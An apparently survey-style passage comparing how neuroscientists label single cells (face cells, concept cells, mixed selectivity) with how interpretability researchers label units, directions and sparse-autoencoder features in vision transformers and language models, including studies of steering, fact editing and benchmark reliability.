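Researchers are now bringing methods they refined on language models back to vision. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on three vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. They labelled about 6,600 features by hand across all layers. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than single units.

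The second layer contains curve detectors. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover the full range, much like the ones in InceptionV1. Other features respond to a position in the picture regardless of what appears there. Earlier researchers had described such features in language models. Some features reflect the division of the picture into patches. For example, one detects L-shaped corners but fails if the corner is split between patches.

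Kim and colleagues encountered three difficulties. Features in the middle layers, such as those for the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, were harder to interpret. The standard way to estimate how one feature affects another relies on gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Studies of circuits in language models usually use short texts, but an image gives the model hundreds of tokens, so a circuit that tracks every interaction between them becomes too large to read.

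They solved the last problem by averaging each feature's activity over all the patches, since many patches carry much the same information. With this and a correction for the noisy gradients, circuits made of features reproduced 94.1% of the behaviour of a standard vision transformer on their measure, compared with 61.4% for circuits made of units. The averaging would be much harder to justify for text because it discards word order, which is all that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Researchers who bring a method back from language to vision can therefore end up adjusting it in a way that works only for pictures.

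The work on vision transformers also complicates what Elhage and colleagues said about polysemantic units. Their experience with vision came mainly from convolutional networks, so moving to language models changed both the kind of network and the kind of data. Kim and colleagues, citing earlier studies, describe vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks. If they are right, some of the trouble researchers had with language models may come from the transformer rather than from language. The evidence is mixed, because ViT-B/32 did no worse than ResNet-50 in the prediction tests once researchers corrected for elimination.

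Steering has also been taken from language models back to vision. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a model that handles both pictures and text a blank white image, added one feature to the activity of its visual part, and asked it what it saw. They compared its answers with descriptions based on the five images that activate the feature most. For one feature, the description from the top images was "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with dark berries. The feature concerned the branches, and the photographs happened to include birds.

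Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 features on which the two approaches differed most by one measure. When the top images came with heat maps of where the feature was active, 125 of the descriptions wrongly named an animal instead of the background. Hiding the inactive parts of each image reduced this to about 20. The error must be less common overall, since these features were chosen because the two approaches disagreed on them.

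Steering did not always produce better descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from each description, and calculated how often such a picture activated the feature more than a randomly chosen photograph did. For one of the two models, pictures drawn from steering descriptions did so 67.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% for descriptions based on top images with heat maps and 83.8% for descriptions based on both.

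## Do single cells carry abstract content in the brain?

Neuroscientists moved from simple images to abstract content long before AI researchers did. After Hubel and Wiesel's success in early visual cortex, others used the same procedure in parts of the brain that deal with faces, people, rules and decisions. They recorded from one cell, varied the input and named the cell after whatever excited it. Their results are the best precedent for applying these methods beyond simple visual content.

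### Face cells and the axis code

In 2003, Doris Tsao and collaborators found regions of the primate brain that are most active when a monkey looks at a face, and named them face patches. Over the next decade, researchers found that some cells in these patches respond only to faces with eyes, and others only to faces with hair. Tsao told Caltech, where the group then worked, that such results were unsatisfying because cells that reacted when the group changed a cartoon face's eyes might also have reacted to many changes that nobody had tried.

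Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, avoided this problem by describing every face with the same 50 numbers. Half of the numbers give the face's shape, such as the distance between the eyes, and half give its appearance apart from shape, such as the complexion. Each cell turned out to follow a simple rule, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as

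r = c·f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers for the face, and c₀ is a constant. The list of weights c defines an axis in the space of possible faces, and the cell's response indicates how far along that axis a face lies.

Suppose one cell's firing rate is 20 + 3 × (eye spacing) + 4 × (face width), with both properties measured in steps from the average. A face of average width with eyes four steps farther apart than average gives 20 + 12 = 32. A face with average eye spacing that is three steps wider than average also gives 32, so the cell fires at the same rate for both faces. A second cell, with a rate of 20 + 4 × (eye spacing) − 3 × (face width), gives 36 for the first face and 11 for the second. Together, the two rates determine both eye spacing and face width, even though neither cell detects a particular face.

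Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by designing faces that looked very different but lay at the same point on a cell's axis. Single cells responded identically to these faces. The researchers could also reconstruct the face a monkey was seeing from the activity of about 200 cells.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the study, objected to the claim that it had cracked the code for recognising faces. They called the idea of one cell for each face a straw man, since other researchers had long ago proposed that populations of cells identify individuals. Their complaint about novelty is fair, but the axis code still exposes a weakness in the usual procedure. A face cell's response rises steadily along its own axis without reaching a peak, so someone who looks for the face that excites the cell most will find an extreme face at one end of the axis and may name the cell after it.

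Tsao's group has since found that the axes change. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each picture with 60 numbers computed from a late layer of AlexNet. For objects, the cells' axes pointed towards the part of this space where faces lie, so a cell's firing rate roughly tracked how much an object resembled a face. The cells used the same axes for faces during the first 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, then switched to different ones within 20 milliseconds. The axis clearly reversed along its main dimensions in 62% of cells in one face patch and 57% in another, while new tuning appeared for finer differences between faces.

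The early code is good for detecting that something is a face, and the later one is good for telling faces apart. Shi and colleagues found that decoders trained on the early responses failed completely on the later ones, and vice versa. A tuning curve averaged over the whole response would blur the two codes. The cells still encode positions along axes, but a correct label has to include the part of the response to which it applies.

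### Cells that respond to a person

Further from the eyes, in the human medial temporal lobe, researchers found cells that look much more like localized detectors. This region includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there to find where a patient's epileptic seizures start, and some of these patients agree to look at pictures while researchers record from single cells.

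Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, described cells that respond to very different pictures of the same person or place. New Scientist's *Why your brain has a 'Jennifer Aniston cell'* (2005) reported that the team first showed each patient 71 to 114 images, and that 132 of the 993 cells sampled fired to at least one. Later work extended the finding beyond pictures. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which argues that such cells are common, describes one that fired to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey, to her written and spoken name, and, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

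The most famous of these cells responded to Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt, but did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 cells responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. The paper calls only those 86 "concept cells".

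Some concept cells do more than react to what the patient sees. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 of them in twelve patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three also fired, after a delay, to pictures of other things, but only when the task required a comparison with the cell's own concept. Barack and Krakauer object that responding to a picture of something falls short of thinking about it when it is absent. The activity of these single cells comes closer to that kind of thinking than the objection would lead one to expect.

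But a concept cell is almost certainly one of many that represent its concept, and it probably represents other concepts too. *When shared concept cells support associations* cites an estimate that about 0.23% of cells in the medial temporal lobe help represent each concept. In a million cells, 2,300 would help represent any given concept, and two unrelated concepts would share about five cells by chance. If a person knows 10,000 concepts, the average cell helps represent 23 of them.

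An experiment with 100 pictures would rarely reveal that a cell responds to many concepts. If each cell responded to a random selection of concepts, about 21% of cells would respond to at least one picture, and 89% of those would respond to exactly one. These cells would look like detectors for a single person or place, although each would also respond to about 22 other concepts that the researchers never showed. Real cells' concepts are not randomly selected, as the Aniston cell's response to a co-star suggests. Still, the calculation shows how a short list of stimuli can make a shared code look like a set of dedicated detectors.

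### What a mixed cell adds

Researchers who recorded from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules, had trouble finding clean labels of any kind for single cells, because many cells there respond to combinations of task variables (mixed selectivity). Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mixed selectivity* that this idea once seemed almost blasphemous, and that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

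They explain the idea with a mouse that decides whether to eat a fruit. The mouse smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, which suggests that this kind of fruit is safe. It then finds a banana or a strawberry, and should eat it only if it matches the smell. Let C be 0 if the smell was banana and 1 if it was strawberry, and let S be 0 if the fruit is a banana and 1 if it is a strawberry. The activity of a purely selective cell depends on only one of these variables. A linearly mixed cell's activity follows a weighted sum of the two, and a nonlinearly mixed cell's activity follows a combination that no weighted sum can reproduce, such as 1 − S × C.

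| Smell | Fruit found | Cell 1: C | Cell 2: S | Cell 3: 1 − S | Cell 4: 1 − S × C | Eat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Banana | Strawberry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Strawberry | Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Strawberry | Strawberry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Now suppose another cell has to make the decision with a linear readout. It multiplies each rate by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. With the three pure cells and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the totals for the two matching rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃, and so do the totals for the two mismatching rows. A readout that outputs "yes" for both matches and "no" for both mismatches would need a larger sum for the matching rows, so no choice of weights works. Linearly mixed cells don't help, because their rates also add up to the same amount in both pairs of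 rows.

Replacing cell 3 with cell 4 solves the problem. If the weights are −1 for cell 1, −1 for cell 2 and −2 for cell 4, the totals in the four rows are −2, −3, −3 and −2, so a threshold of −2.5 gives the right answer in every row.

Four situations allow 2⁴ = 16 yes-or-no rules. A linear readout of pure or linearly mixed cells can implement 14 of them. The two it can't implement are "yes if the fruit and smell match" and its opposite, exclusive or (XOR). With the nonlinearly mixed cell, the readout can implement all 16. In activity space, the pure cells place the points for the four situations on a plane. The nonlinear cell moves one of those points off the plane, which raises the dimensionality from two to three.

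The advantage grows quickly with the number of situations. Twenty-four situations allow about 16.8 million yes-or-no rules. By a standard counting theorem, a linear readout can implement at most 4,096 of these rules if the points representing the situations lie in a three-dimensional space. It can implement all of them if the points spread out in as many dimensions as possible.

Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) point out in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that the nonlinear mixing behind this flexibility also makes it harder to generalise, because the code for one variable changes when another variable does. In the table, with cells 1, 2 and 4, changing the fruit from banana to strawberry moves the activity by (0, 1, 0) after a banana smell and by (0, 1, −1) after a strawberry smell. These directions are 45 degrees apart.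 Steering vectors in language models have the same problem when the differences used to compute them point in different directions.

Mixing all variables would also require many cells. Tye and colleagues estimate that the number grows as 2ⱽ for V yes-or-no variables, so 20 variables would need about a million cells. If the 20 variables are split evenly between two tasks and the brain never has to combine variables across tasks, 2,048 cells are enough. Tye and colleagues suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals help select which variables to mix at a given moment.

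### Mixing and mistakes

The most influential evidence that animals use such a code comes from Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they had seen them. With 12 possible sequences and two ways of testing memory, the task had 24 conditions.

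A population decoder could recover each aspect of the task even after the researchers had removed every cell's preference for that aspect. This is possible because a cell can carry information about an aspect even when its preferences cancel out on average. For example, a cell that fires only when the fruit matches the smell responds to bananas half the time and to strawberries half the time. Its tuning curve for fruit is flat, so the usual procedure would discard it as uninformative.

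The dimensionality of the activity was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made mistakes. During those mistakes, a decoder could still identify the objects that the monkey had seen, but the nonlinear mixing that would let a simple readout use this information flexibly had weakened. This is good evidence that mixing matters to behaviour, but it is only a correlation, because Rigotti and colleagues did not remove the mixing to see whether mistakes would follow.

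*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, a study of mice choosing which way to turn in a maze, supports the link. The correct turn depended on the XOR combination of two cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried on average 86% less information about this combination when the mouse turned the wrong way. The difference was similar but smaller in primary visual cortex.

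Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found much less. Their two monkeys saw a square, waited three seconds and saw a second square. The monkeys had to keep their gaze still if the second square was in the same place as the first, and look at it if it was somewhere else. In 35 of 404 prefrontal cells (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal cells (4.4%), the cell's preference for certain places depended on whether the square came first or second. At the study's significance threshold, noise alone would produce about 20 such prefrontal cells and 33 such parietal cells, so the parietal result is no better than chance.

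Mixing was also just as strong when the monkeys made mistakes. On the researchers' measure, the prefrontal average was 0.95 for correct answers and 0.96 for errors. They caution that mixing was already so low that they might have missed a further drop, and they had fewer errors than correct answers to analyse. In the same recordings, mixing increased within each session as the monkeys learned where the squares tended to appear, which suggests it has some role in flexible behaviour.

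The two monkey studies used different tasks, which may explain much of their disagreement. One task required remembering an ordered pair of objects for two kinds of test, which combines more variables than comparing two positions, as the other did. The brain may also need low-dimensional representations at some stages. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal cells first represented the numbers together with details such as their order, and then represented the decision in a few dimensions that didn't depend on the numbers. This "same or different" signal generalised to new pairs. The study also found purely selective cells alongside mixed ones.

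### Tuned cells that a decision can do without

Even a cell with a clear label may not do what the label implies. The best-known test uses the task in which a monkey judges which way dots are drifting. Cells in the middle temporal area (MT) signal the motion. Activity in cells of the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) builds up with the evidence, and for years these were the textbook example of cells that make a decision.

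Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, used a drug to silence areas MT and LIP in monkeys. Silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them, even though the researchers had targeted LIP cells with strong decision-related activity. Silencing LIP did change which targets the monkeys looked at when they were free to choose, so the drug was working.

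Later experiments found that silencing LIP did affect decisions. Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions*, found that it impaired them, especially when the pictures to be judged were in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells covered. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*, found clear biases that faded while the cells were still silent, presumably because other areas took over. LIP may therefore contribute to these decisions without being indispensable. Researchers could not have determined the cells' role from their tuning.

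Looking at whole populations doesn't solve this problem, because a population can also carry a readable decision signal that the animal could manage without. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which single LIP cells mixed relevant and irrelevant information, and only their combined activity showed the build-up. Whether averaging over many trials creates such a build-up is a separate dispute.

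Such signals are also very common. The International Brain Laboratory (2025) recorded from more than 600,000 cells across 279 brain areas in 139 mice for *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. The mice saw a striped pattern on one side of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Signals related to the pattern appeared briefly in the expected visual areas and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, while signals related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. A researcher who had recorded in only one of these areas could easily have found cells tuned to the mouse's action and concluded that the action was decided there.

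### Whether cells come in kinds

The brain-wide map also helps researchers test whether cells fall into distinct groups, which matters for any catalogue of cells or units. They measure how strongly each task variable affects each cell, then plot every cell as a point. Clusters of points indicate distinct kinds of cell, while an even spread means that any grouping is the researcher's own. Clusters don't guarantee simple labels, however. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of the rat's frontal cortex that found clear clusters, but every task variable could be decoded from each cluster.

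In *Rarely Categorical, Always High-Dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to more than 14,000 cells in 43 cortical regions from the brain-wide map. Within single regions, clusters were rare and limited to primary sensory areas, where signals from the senses first reach the cortex. Regions with weaker clustering had higher-dimensional activity. This is what critics of interpretability's origins would predict. Hubel and Wiesel worked in one of the few kinds of cortical area where the data give some support for sorting cells into types, and others then did the same in areas where the support is much weaker.

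Primary visual cortex is less neatly organised than this contrast suggests. In *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014) review recordings that showed no correlation between a cell's selectivity for colour and its selectivity for orientation. This counts against the earlier view that colour cells and orientation cells form separate groups. The recordings also showed no difference in colour responses between the patches of tissue where researchers had expected colour cells to cluster and the tissue around them. Rentzeperis and colleagues argue that concentrating on single cells had hidden the weak preferences of individual cells, which can add up to a strong signal across a population.

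In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that two constraints favour giving each variable its own cell: firing rates can't be negative, and spikes use energy. Suppose two independent variables, x and y, each range evenly from 0 to 1. If one cell fires at rate x and another at rate y, their average total rate is 1. Two cells that each mix the variables could carry the same information with rates (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2, but the second rate would sometimes be negative. Adding 1/√2 to the second rate prevents this but brings the average total to 1.41, which is 41% more spikes than the unmixed cells need.

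This saving occurs only if the variables are independent and the task doesn't require combining them nonlinearly. Where it applies, a single cell's tuning can reveal the algorithm the brain uses. Whittington and Dorrell cite prefrontal cells tuned to abstract variables, such as progress through a task or the action of reversing a sequence. They also note that place cells, which fire at particular locations, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced ones, can look very similar in a low-dimensional summary of population activity, so someone who ignored the single cells might miss that the two types do different jobs.

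These examples don't necessarily conflict with what Posani and colleagues found. A mouse turning a wheel towards a striped pattern has little reason to represent progress or reversal, so cells tuned to them would not have shown up as a group. Whether a cell counts as mixed also depends on the variables the researcher picks. Tye and colleagues give the example of a cell that responds to both written and spoken praise, which is mixed if the variables are writing and speech but pure if the variable is praise. Dimensionality doesn't depend on this choice, because it describes how the population's responses are arranged, regardless of how the researcher labels them.

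### Single cells and the meaning of words

The closest comparison with language models comes from recordings of people listening to speech. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded single cells in the left prefrontal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. They sorted the words the patients heard into nine groups by meaning, such as food, animals and actions. About one cell in seven responded selectively to one of the groups. The cells distinguished words that sound the same but differ in meaning, such as "sun" and "son", and their responses to a word depended on the sentence around it.

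These cells respond selectively to something abstract, but a category such as food is far broader than the meaning of a word. To identify a particular meaning, a listener's brain would have to combine responses from many cells.

Recordings from the hippocampus show more clearly why researchers need to study populations of cells. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of cells while people listened to stories. Single cells responded to words from several unrelated categories, much as polysemantic units do. The population's activity resembled the vectors in a language model, in that words with more similar meanings in context generally produced more similar patterns. For words with very similar meanings, however, this relationship reversed.

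The hippocampus is also one of the places where researchers find concept cells. The two kinds of study may describe its cells so differently partly because they use different stimuli. A session with a hundred pictures offers few chances to find a second thing that a cell responds to, while a story offers thousands. If this explanation is right, some of the cells that researchers named after one person would have looked polysemantic if the patient had listened to an audiobook instead.

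### Which parts of the method failed

Naming a cell after the stimulus that drives it most strongly failed even before researchers studied abstract thought. Face cells have no best face in any useful sense, and concept cells probably respond to concepts that nobody tested. Recording from more cells would not have corrected those names, because the mistake is treating a cell's strongest response as its meaning. Inferring a cell's function from its tuning also failed, and recording from populations does not solve that problem either. Only interventions could show that monkeys relied far more on MT than on LIP to judge the dots.

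Measuring how a cell's response changes with the input has held up much better. In face patches, this approach worked once Chang and Tsao varied all the properties together and combined the results across cells. In prefrontal cortex, it also requires varying several things at once, because a cell that signals a combination can look unresponsive to each part tested separately.

The axis code lends some support to the idea of features, since a direction in the space of faces predicts a cell's response far better than any one face does. Nonlinear mixing is harder to reconcile with that idea, because researchers may be able to decode a variable from a population in every situation without finding a single direction that works in all of them. Researchers who find a direction in one context therefore need to test it in others before they treat it as the brain's, or a model's, representation of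 a concept.

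## Do single units or directions carry concepts in language models?

The first well-known detector in a language model was a single unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. One of its 4,096 units tracked the reviewer's attitude. A classifier that used only this unit classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for one that used every unit. The network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers held the unit at a high value, and hostile ones when they held it at a low value.

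The intervention makes this better evidence than a tuning curve alone, but it doesn't show that sentiment was stored only in that unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the unit and found that a classifier trained on the others did almost as well. A classifier trained on 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment unit alone. Morcos and colleagues had similarly found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance in image classifiers.

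### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the usual way of labelling units in a transformer. They picked units at random from BERT's last layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 responded most strongly to those about what a song means. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences described historical events, or perhaps just began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of coats and briefcases.

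A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have found a convincing label for the unit. Across four collections, each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for units and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences.

A direction in BERT can seem to represent different concepts in different collections of text because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along a direction in one collection are therefore neighbours and may share a pattern. Those in another collection may share a different pattern, and neither pattern need have anything to do with the direction itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which the frequency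 of a word rose steadily, and some of these held in more than one collection. They advised testing every label on several kinds of text.

Vision researchers had already debated a similar question. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that the images that most activate a random direction look as coherent as those that most activate a single unit. Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that units in image classifiers matched many more visual concepts than random directions did. The BERT study tested a different kind of unit, so comparing it with these results doesn't show that units mean something in vision and nothing in language. The study's "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, the counterpart of the residual stream. A unit in an image classifier applies a threshold to its own summed input, which encourages features to line up with units during training. Nothing comparable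 acts on each coordinate of the hidden state. The study is therefore strong evidence against labels based on top examples from one source, but weaker evidence against the claim that MLP units carry concepts.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that MLP units that promote one particular next token may be less prone to the illusion, because the token gives the label a fixed reference point. The prompts that most activated these units also came from at least two kinds of text.

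In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on only a few MLP units at a time, sometimes just one, to detect more than 100 properties of text in seven models. Middle layers contained units that seemed dedicated to a broad property, such as French text, and removing the French unit harmed the model's predictions on French in particular. Early layers represented many word pairs, such as "social security", with combinations of units. Each unit also responded to many other pairs, so only the combination was specific. Some concepts therefore have something close to a unit of their own, while others are spread over several units, as superposition predicts.

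### Stored facts

Researchers have also asked whether facts, such as the city where a building stands, have a specific location in a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the vectors for the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original activity at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring it at the subject's last token, in a single middle layer, regained an average of 8.7 points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that token.

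The team then changed facts by editing one MLP weight matrix. Their method treats the matrix as a look-up table in which a vector for the subject retrieves a vector of information about it. Suppose a matrix returns the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. To make (1, 0) retrieve (0, 1) instead, an edit can add a correction proportional to the input's first number. That number is 0 in the second input, so its result stays the same. But the result for (0.6, 0.8) changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), which is how an edit can damage other facts. The team's method adjusts the correction to protect common inputs. Such an edit could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in prompts with different wording.

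An edit may succeed without changing the place where the fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relation in GPT-J, a larger model, between where tracing located a fact and where editing it worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where restoring the activity had little effect. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success well, and adding the tracing result barely improved the prediction.

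This doesn't refute the original tracing result, because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override information that comes from another. But it means a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored a fact. The experiments on monkeys showed that measuring tuning without intervening can mislead. Here both teams intervened, and the layers that mattered for recovering a fact were still a poor guide to the layers that mattered for changing it.

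### What sparse autoencoders found

Because so many units were hard to label, researchers turned to the directions, called features, that sparse autoencoders find. In a blind comparison by Bricken and colleagues, the median interpretability score was 0 out of 14 for units in a small language model and 12 for features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

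This feature is the best evidence that a direction can act as a localized detector. It is abstract, responds across languages and media, and changes the model's behaviour when it is changed. But the list of features it came from was incomplete. Although the model could name every London borough, the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

The features in a list also depend on how researchers produce it. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several. Bricken and colleagues' feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three. *A is for Absorption* (David Chanin and others, 2024) describes feature absorption, in which a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that word already includes the first-letter information. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because one active feature that points between the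 directions for the initial letter and the word incurs a smaller penalty than two active features. The S feature's strongest examples may then all begin with S, even though the feature misses some S words for no visible reason.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and changed only those weights between runs. About 30% of the features were shared across runs. If features were the model's own basic elements, different runs should mostly find the same ones. A feature that appears in every run could still be real, and so could one that some runs miss because the dictionary is limited, but a researcher can't distinguish the two from a single run.

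### Comparisons with simpler methods

An unstable list might still be useful. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested features on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, and gave 144 labelled examples per concept to the methods that need training. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and falls sharply if the text is not fluent, ignores the instruction or lacks the concept.

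| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activities | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

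Most of the autoencoder's shortfall in detection came from the descriptions of its features. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best separated the labelled texts, instead of the one whose description matched the concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. An automatic system had written the descriptions, and Wu and colleagues note that it favours particular words over broader ideas. But counting words did about as well as the better-chosen features, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found anything abstract.

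Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. A direction trained for both detection and steering steered far better than the autoencoder features, so the poor results are evidence against assuming that a direction which responds to a concept also produces it, not against directions in general.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, traced part of the problem to this assumption. They gave each feature an input score, for how well the tokens that activate it match the tokens it is expected to promote, and an output score, for how much it actually promotes them. Features rarely scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. One late feature made the model write about hair, but none of the tokens that activated it most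 were words for hair, so a researcher who labelled it from those tokens would have missed its effect.

Keeping only features with high output scores raised the steering score in one layer of the larger Gemma model from 0.293 to 0.546. In the same layer, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, scored 0.602 and prompting scored 1.075. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic labels with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, give their posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Its features came close to LoRA but did worse than prompting. Both studies improved the average by discarding features that failed a test. They show that some features steer well, but not that a dictionary has a good feature for every concept a user might want.

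Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a higher-stakes task, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on others. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that saw only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

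*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar result across many datasets. Autoencoder features sometimes beat simpler methods on one dataset, but adding them to a mixture of simpler methods did not consistently improve performance. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a stronger method to compare against.

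Sam Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), an earlier study of circuits made from such features, disputed what the DeepMind experiment had tested. Marks thought that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not yield classifiers that work better on new data. Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept might overlap with harmful intent without matching the benchmark's definition. A probe trained on the benchmark would then perform better because it learned the benchmark's concept, while the autoencoder correctly represented the model's. This is possible, but it would not explain why the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information that the probe could use.

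### How much the scores mean

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. However, three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well without recovering most of the directions that make it up.

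They then trained autoencoders on real language models with some components fixed at or near random values. These restricted versions nearly matched normal ones in automatic interpretability scores (0.87 against 0.90) and in classification from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and did slightly better in targeted editing (0.73 against 0.72). The remaining components could learn to compensate, so normal autoencoders may still find real structure, but the usual scores give little evidence of it. Five years earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues had run a similar check on BERT and found that random directions looked as meaningful as single units.

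In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse. Chanin also compared four variants of one design and found that only seven of 34 scores clearly reflected differences between them. Four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activity, which had misled researchers on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

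### A circuit of 200 units

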